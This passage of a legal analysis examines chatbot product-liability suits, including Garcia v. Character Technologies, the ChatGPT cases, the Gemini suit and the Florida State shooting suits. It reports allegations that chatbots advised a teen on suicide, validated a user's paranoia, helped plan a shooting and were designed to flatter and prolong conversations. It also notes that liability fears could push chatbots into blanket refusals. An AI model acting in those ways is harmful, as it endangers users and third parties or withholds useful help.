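At a hearing in April 2025, Garcia said she wished to drop Alphabet from the case. Judge Conway dismissed the claims against the company without prejudice, which left Garcia free to refile them. A new complaint that July omitted Alphabet and added Sewell's father as a plaintiff.

The founders argued that a Florida court had no power over them because they had no relevant connection to the state. Garcia conceded that the usual rules did not give the court that power. She argued instead that Character Technologies was their "alter ego", meaning that they had dominated the company and misused it so badly that the court could treat its dealings in Florida as their own. Judge Conway denied their motions for the time being so that Garcia could gather evidence, but let them try again after 90 days. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, overstated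 the ruling when it announced that the founders "were subject to the Court's jurisdiction". The judge had written "if the Court has jurisdiction".

Both founders renewed their challenge on 19 August 2025, according to MLex's *Character.AI co-founders argue they don't belong in Florida lawsuit over teen's suicide* (2025). Shazeer said the company had its own board, payroll and accounts, and had raised nearly $200 million, mostly from outside investors. His lawyers argued that even if he had founded it to avoid Google's safety rules, that would not be a misuse of the corporate form. Garcia's lawyers replied that he was its chief executive, sole director and majority shareholder, and had created it to release a product he knew was unsafe. Shazeer had sworn that he became a minority shareholder in about March 2023, shortly before Sewell downloaded the app. The dispute was still going on in December,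 according to Capriel's *Character.AI Exec Can't Exit Teen's Suicide Suit, Mom Argues* (2025).

### The refused appeal and the settlement

A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss usually has to wait before appealing. But a federal judge can allow an immediate appeal on a controlling and debatable question of law if that might significantly speed up the case, according to the free speech group FIRE's page about *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Character Technologies and Google both asked for an immediate appeal. Mealey's *Family* (2025) reports that the request concerned the rulings on the First Amendment and on aiding and abetting, and does not mention the product question.

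Two technology industry groups, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), wrote a brief supporting Google, and FIRE wrote one urging the judge to allow the appeal. Judge Conway denied four requests to file outside briefs because she considered them unhelpful at that point, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025).

The judge then refused to allow an immediate appeal in July 2025. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she said that the case would go forward even if the appeals court reversed her, and that the appeals court would have to examine the family's factual allegations. A reversal would not necessarily have ended the case, even though the defendants claimed that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. She had said only that she was not prepared to call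 the chatbot's output speech, and the appeals court could have disagreed with her about that while leaving open whether the First Amendment protected the company from each claim.

The parties had until May 2026 to gather evidence. Garcia's lawyers said the most significant evidence of causation so far was a message that Sewell had sent to a character minutes before he died. The message is blacked out in the public version of their filing, and Garcia told the Senate that she had not been allowed to read it because the company claimed it as a trade secret.

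Character Technologies had meanwhile added parental controls and barred users under 18 from open-ended chats, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). These changes resemble some of the safeguards Garcia said were missing, but they are not an admission that the earlier design was defective.

On 7 January 2026, news outlets reported that Google and Character Technologies had agreed to settle Garcia's suit along with four other families' cases. The terms were not disclosed. An agreement to settle does not formally close a case, which normally must also be dismissed. The timeline in Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* ends with the agreement and lists no ruling on the founders' challenge.

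## The product question in later suits and bills

Because *Garcia* settled, no appeals court reviewed Judge Conway's ruling, and judges in other chatbot cases are free to disagree with it. By June 2026, people had brought more than 20 suits against OpenAI over harm they blame on ChatGPT, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. The rulings reported so far in the main suits are about procedure, such as which court should hear a case, and none decides whether a chatbot is a product.

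### The ChatGPT cases in California

Adam Raine died by suicide at 16. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him on how to kill himself and offered to help write his suicide note, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a post on a Minnesota law journal's site. That November, the two legal groups that had brought Garcia's suit asked California's courts to handle the Raine case together with seven of their own cases. Five of the eight cases concern deaths and two concern minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.

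The lawyers argued that ChatGPT was defective because its design made people psychologically dependent on it. They listed its memory for intimate details, its humanlike mannerisms, its tendency to agree with users and prolong conversations, and its availability at any hour. The memory feature fits Judge Conway's idea of design well because it works the same way whatever ChatGPT says. The tendency to agree is harder to classify because it shows up only in the replies. Every website is available at any hour, so it is hard to see that feature as a defect by itself.

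Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026. Reports differ on how many cases he coordinated, but the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists 12, the original eight and four later ones. He left out a thirteenth because nobody had shown that the parties received proper notice of it. OpenAI supported coordination and Adam's father opposed it.

The official title is now "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", although the lawyers had proposed "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation". The title is a label, not a ruling that ChatGPT is a product. Judge Murphy did not have to decide that question, because he put all 12 cases on hold until a coordination judge took over and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime.

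### *Lyons v. OpenAI*

In a related case in federal court in San Francisco, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusion that family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him. In August 2025, after hundreds of hours of conversation with the chatbot, Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The estate relies on the consumer expectations test, arguing that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to validate a user's paranoia and endanger his relatives.

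OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the case because a state suit over Adams's death, part of the coordinated proceedings, raises many of the same issues. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He doubted that the state case would resolve everything, since a failure to warn claim depends on which risk the company knew about, and a company might know that its chatbot could lead users to harm themselves but not that it could lead them to harm others. He also said that federal courts routinely handle product liability claims. That was a reason for keeping the case and does not mean that he accepted ChatGPT as a product.

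### Google and Gemini

A father whose son died by suicide is suing Google over its own chatbot, Gemini. Google and its parent, Alphabet, moved to dismiss the suit on 15 May 2026, arguing that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable for product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

This objection differs from the one in *Garcia*, where the defendants called the app a service. A design defect is supposed to be present in every unit, whereas a chatbot writes new text each time and may answer the same question in two ways. But plenty of products respond differently to different conditions. An aircraft's autopilot never steers quite the same course twice, and an engineer can still show that its design is unsafe. The variation is more of a problem when proving the defect. A plaintiff may have to run many test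 conversations on the version of the model her relative used to show that the harmful replies were a tendency and not a fluke, and that version may no longer be available to the public.

### The Florida State University shooting

The argument that ChatGPT cannot be a product has come up most directly in Florida. On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee and wounded several others. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026. At least three survivors have also sued. One of them, Madison Askins, filed a *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Another, Reese Gourley, sued in August, as Sutton (2026) reported in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

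Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the accused student talked to ChatGPT for months and that it gave him information about his guns and helped him plan the attack. Her product theory is that ChatGPT lacked adequate safeguards. She argues that it should have recognised from the conversations as a whole that he was planning to hurt people, and should have passed the conversations to a human reviewer. She also accuses OpenAI of failing to warn the public and of letting a dangerous person keep using the chatbot. The student is a defendant too.

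OpenAI denied wrongdoing, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. A spokesperson said that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal. In an earlier motion against one of the suits, the company argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October 2026 it asked the court to dismiss three of the suits. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports its argument that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT can't be a product, "much less a defective one". Joshi has replied to a separate argument, telling the court that the First Amendment does not protect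 OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No ruling on the product argument had been reported by early December.

Florida law very probably governs these suits. They are in federal court because the parties come from different states, so the judges must follow Florida's rules for choosing which law applies. Those rules normally select the law of the place where the injury happened, unless another state has a closer connection to the dispute. OpenAI designed ChatGPT in California, but the shooting took place in Tallahassee. OpenAI's terms of use specify California law, but a contract with the gunman does not bind the people he shot. The judges will therefore start from the same precedents as Judge Conway, including *West* and *Aubin*. They sit in a different federal district and need not follow her ruling, though it is the obvious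 one for the plaintiffs to cite.

### How a third person's crime changes the case

Sewell Setzer, who died, had used the app himself, while Chabba took no part in the gunman's conversations. That difference alone does not defeat a product claim, because in *West* the Florida Supreme Court allowed injured bystanders to sue.

Causation is harder to prove, because somebody else decided to commit murder and OpenAI can argue that his decision, not the software, caused the deaths. Florida courts generally hold a defendant liable despite another person's crime only if the crime was foreseeable. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court held that a store could be liable for selling a rifle to a drunk man who then shot his former girlfriend. A jury could find that the store clerk was able to see that the buyer was drunk. Joshi has to show that months of typed questions should have been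 as clear a signal to OpenAI as the buyer's drunkenness was to the clerk. The rule adopted in *Kitchen* also concerns people who supply a "chattel", and OpenAI could say that a chatbot isn't one, so the product question can arise even in a claim that isn't labeled product liability.

Joshi's failure to warn claim looks weak. A notice that ChatGPT might help the gunman plan an attack would hardly have stopped him, and the victims had no reason to read one. Joshi says that warnings could have helped bystanders, the police and OpenAI itself detect the danger earlier, but a company does not need a warning label to inform itself. Parts of the claim also concern users who fixate on identifiable people, which does not match her account of the shooting.

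The distinction between design and content also applies differently here. A claim that ChatGPT explained how a weapon works is about information, like the claim of the poisoned readers in the mushroom guide case. If ChatGPT's answers were accurate, the claim is weaker than theirs, because the information those readers received was wrong. The claim that ChatGPT had no system for spotting danger across many conversations is stronger, because it depends on what the gunman typed and would stand even if every reply had been harmless.

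But this is an odd kind of defect. A smoke alarm that stays silent in a fire is defective because people buy it to detect fires, whereas people don't use ChatGPT to have it report them. Joshi would answer that OpenAI monitored accounts and could suspend them, so detecting dangerous users was already part of how it ran the product. That may be true, but it makes her claim sound like one about a badly run service, which she could pursue in negligence without proving that ChatGPT is a product.

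The Florida Attorney General's separate suit against OpenAI and Altman includes claims of product liability and failure to warn, according to The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. The article argues that AI companies are easier targets than social media platforms because there is "no third party to blame" for what a chatbot writes. That holds for a case like *Raine*, but the Tallahassee cases involve an obvious third party, even though he did not write the replies. In another procedural ruling, a federal judge sent the state's suit back to a Florida state court in September, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

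### *K.G.M. v. Meta* and the importance of the label

A California case over social media shows that plaintiffs can win even when a court doesn't treat a platform as a product. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that features of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube had addicted young users and damaged their mental health. They brought a negligence claim and four product liability claims. The court rejected all four product liability claims at the pleading stage because it regarded the platforms as services, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. In March 2026, a jury nevertheless found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their features.

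The court rejected the product claims for two reasons. It reasoned that a social media platform is not tangible, and that each person uses social media differently, so neither the consumer expectations test nor the risk-benefit test would work. The court said that using product law would be "like trying to fit a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole", and it considered negligence law flexible enough for new technology.

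Google could use the second reason for Gemini, since conversations with a chatbot vary even more than social media feeds do. SCOCAblog replies that this confuses the product with its output. A hammer is a product whether the buyer builds a house with it or hangs a picture. This reply works for features that are the same for every user, such as endless scrolling or a chatbot's memory. It works less well when the complaint is about a particular answer, because a chatbot, unlike a hammer, composes its output.

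Other California courts have disagreed with *K.G.M.* In *Neville v. Snap*, families alleged that Snapchat's design had helped drug dealers sell fentanyl to children who then died. The court called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims go forward because it could not decide from the complaint alone how the law applied to such an app. Like the Tallahassee suits, *Neville* involved crimes by other people. Courts applying California law have also split over whether the Uber app is a product. None of these trial court decisions binds the judge in the coordinated ChatGPT cases.

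The *K.G.M.* verdict suggests that the product label matters less than the dispute over it implies, at least when the evidence of carelessness is good. The jury could find the companies at fault for their design choices without anyone deciding whether a platform is a product. *Garcia* also supports this, since Judge Conway's ruling on the duty of care did not depend on the app being a product.

The product label still matters when a company can show that it tested its chatbot as thoroughly as anyone in the industry, because an injured user would then probably need strict liability to win. It also affects who is liable, because the rules for component manufacturers that Garcia used against Google assume there is a product for the component to be part of. The jury in *K.G.M.* never considered whether the platforms were defective, so the case doesn't show whether a jury would have found them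 defective.

### Bills that would make chatbots products

A legislature could settle by definition whether chatbots are products. A New Jersey bill would classify them as products. That would be a real change, because the Third Circuit held that a tool for scoring defendants' risk was not a product under the state's existing statute.

The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025, about two weeks after Garcia testified to the Senate. It would let injured people and attorneys general bring federal product liability claims, including claims for defective design and failure to warn.

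If Congress passed the bill, OpenAI could no longer defend against such a claim by arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product. Plaintiffs would still have to prove a defect and a causal link, which would be the harder parts of the Tallahassee suits. A company could also still argue that a claim over its chatbot's words punishes speech, because a statute can't override the First Amendment.

Florida's attorney general instead wants a law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring on companies whose chatbots participate in criminal activity, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. Such a law could cover a shooting without anyone having to decide whether the chatbot was a product. "Participate" would be hard to define, since a search engine can also give a criminal accurate information.

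The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. It applies only to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants can recover for medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. A court may presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect was likely. A maker's liability is not reduced because another person's act contributed to the harm, which is the point OpenAI is contesting in Florida.

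Even so, the directive does not resolve the problem that Judge Conway faced. Its preamble says that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. European courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's reply is more like a page of an e-book or the behaviour of a machine. The second seems better, because the company sells software that generates replies, whereas an e-book is a fixed text.

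### Would strict liability deter useful AI?

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argues that strict liability would deter useful AI. This argument is strongest where a chatbot does a lot of good that its maker is not paid for. For example, a million people might talk to a free chatbot when they feel low at night. Most feel a little better, and a few come to serious harm. If the company must pay for the harm and earns nothing from the benefit, its cheapest response is to make the chatbot refuse to discuss low moods at all. Many people would then lose a useful conversation, but their loss would not come before a court.

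The opposing argument is that strict liability moves the cost of injuries to the companies that profit from the product. SCOCAblog traces it to Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court, who wrote in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* that manufacturers can anticipate hazards that the public cannot, and can insure against them. An injured customer may face a ruinous loss, but a manufacturer can treat insurance as a cost of doing business. The blog applies this reasoning to social media companies, whose algorithms users cannot inspect. Users cannot inspect the algorithms of companies that train chatbots either.

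McGinnis's side can answer that a bottling company knows roughly how many bottles will burst, while nobody yet knows how often a chatbot will contribute to a death or how much of the blame to assign to it. Insurers may charge so much for that uncertainty that only large companies can afford coverage. Negligence law already holds careless companies liable, as *K.G.M.* shows, without making careful ones pay.

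A family that relies on negligence has to find the company's careless decision, which is difficult because the company holds most of the evidence. Strict liability would not have let Garcia read her son's blacked-out message, but it would have made her case depend less on what the company knew and when.

Strict liability also requires a defect, so companies would not have to pay for every injury that follows a conversation. McGinnis's worry is stronger under Florida's consumer expectations test than under the risk-utility test, under which a chatbot's benefits always count in its maker's favour.

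The case for strict liability is better for the safeguards Garcia said were missing than for the factual answers at issue in Tallahassee. A company afraid of being sued over accurate answers will give fewer of them to everyone. If it is instead afraid of being sued over missing age checks, it can add them, which makes the chatbot somewhat less convenient and private for adults but just as useful.
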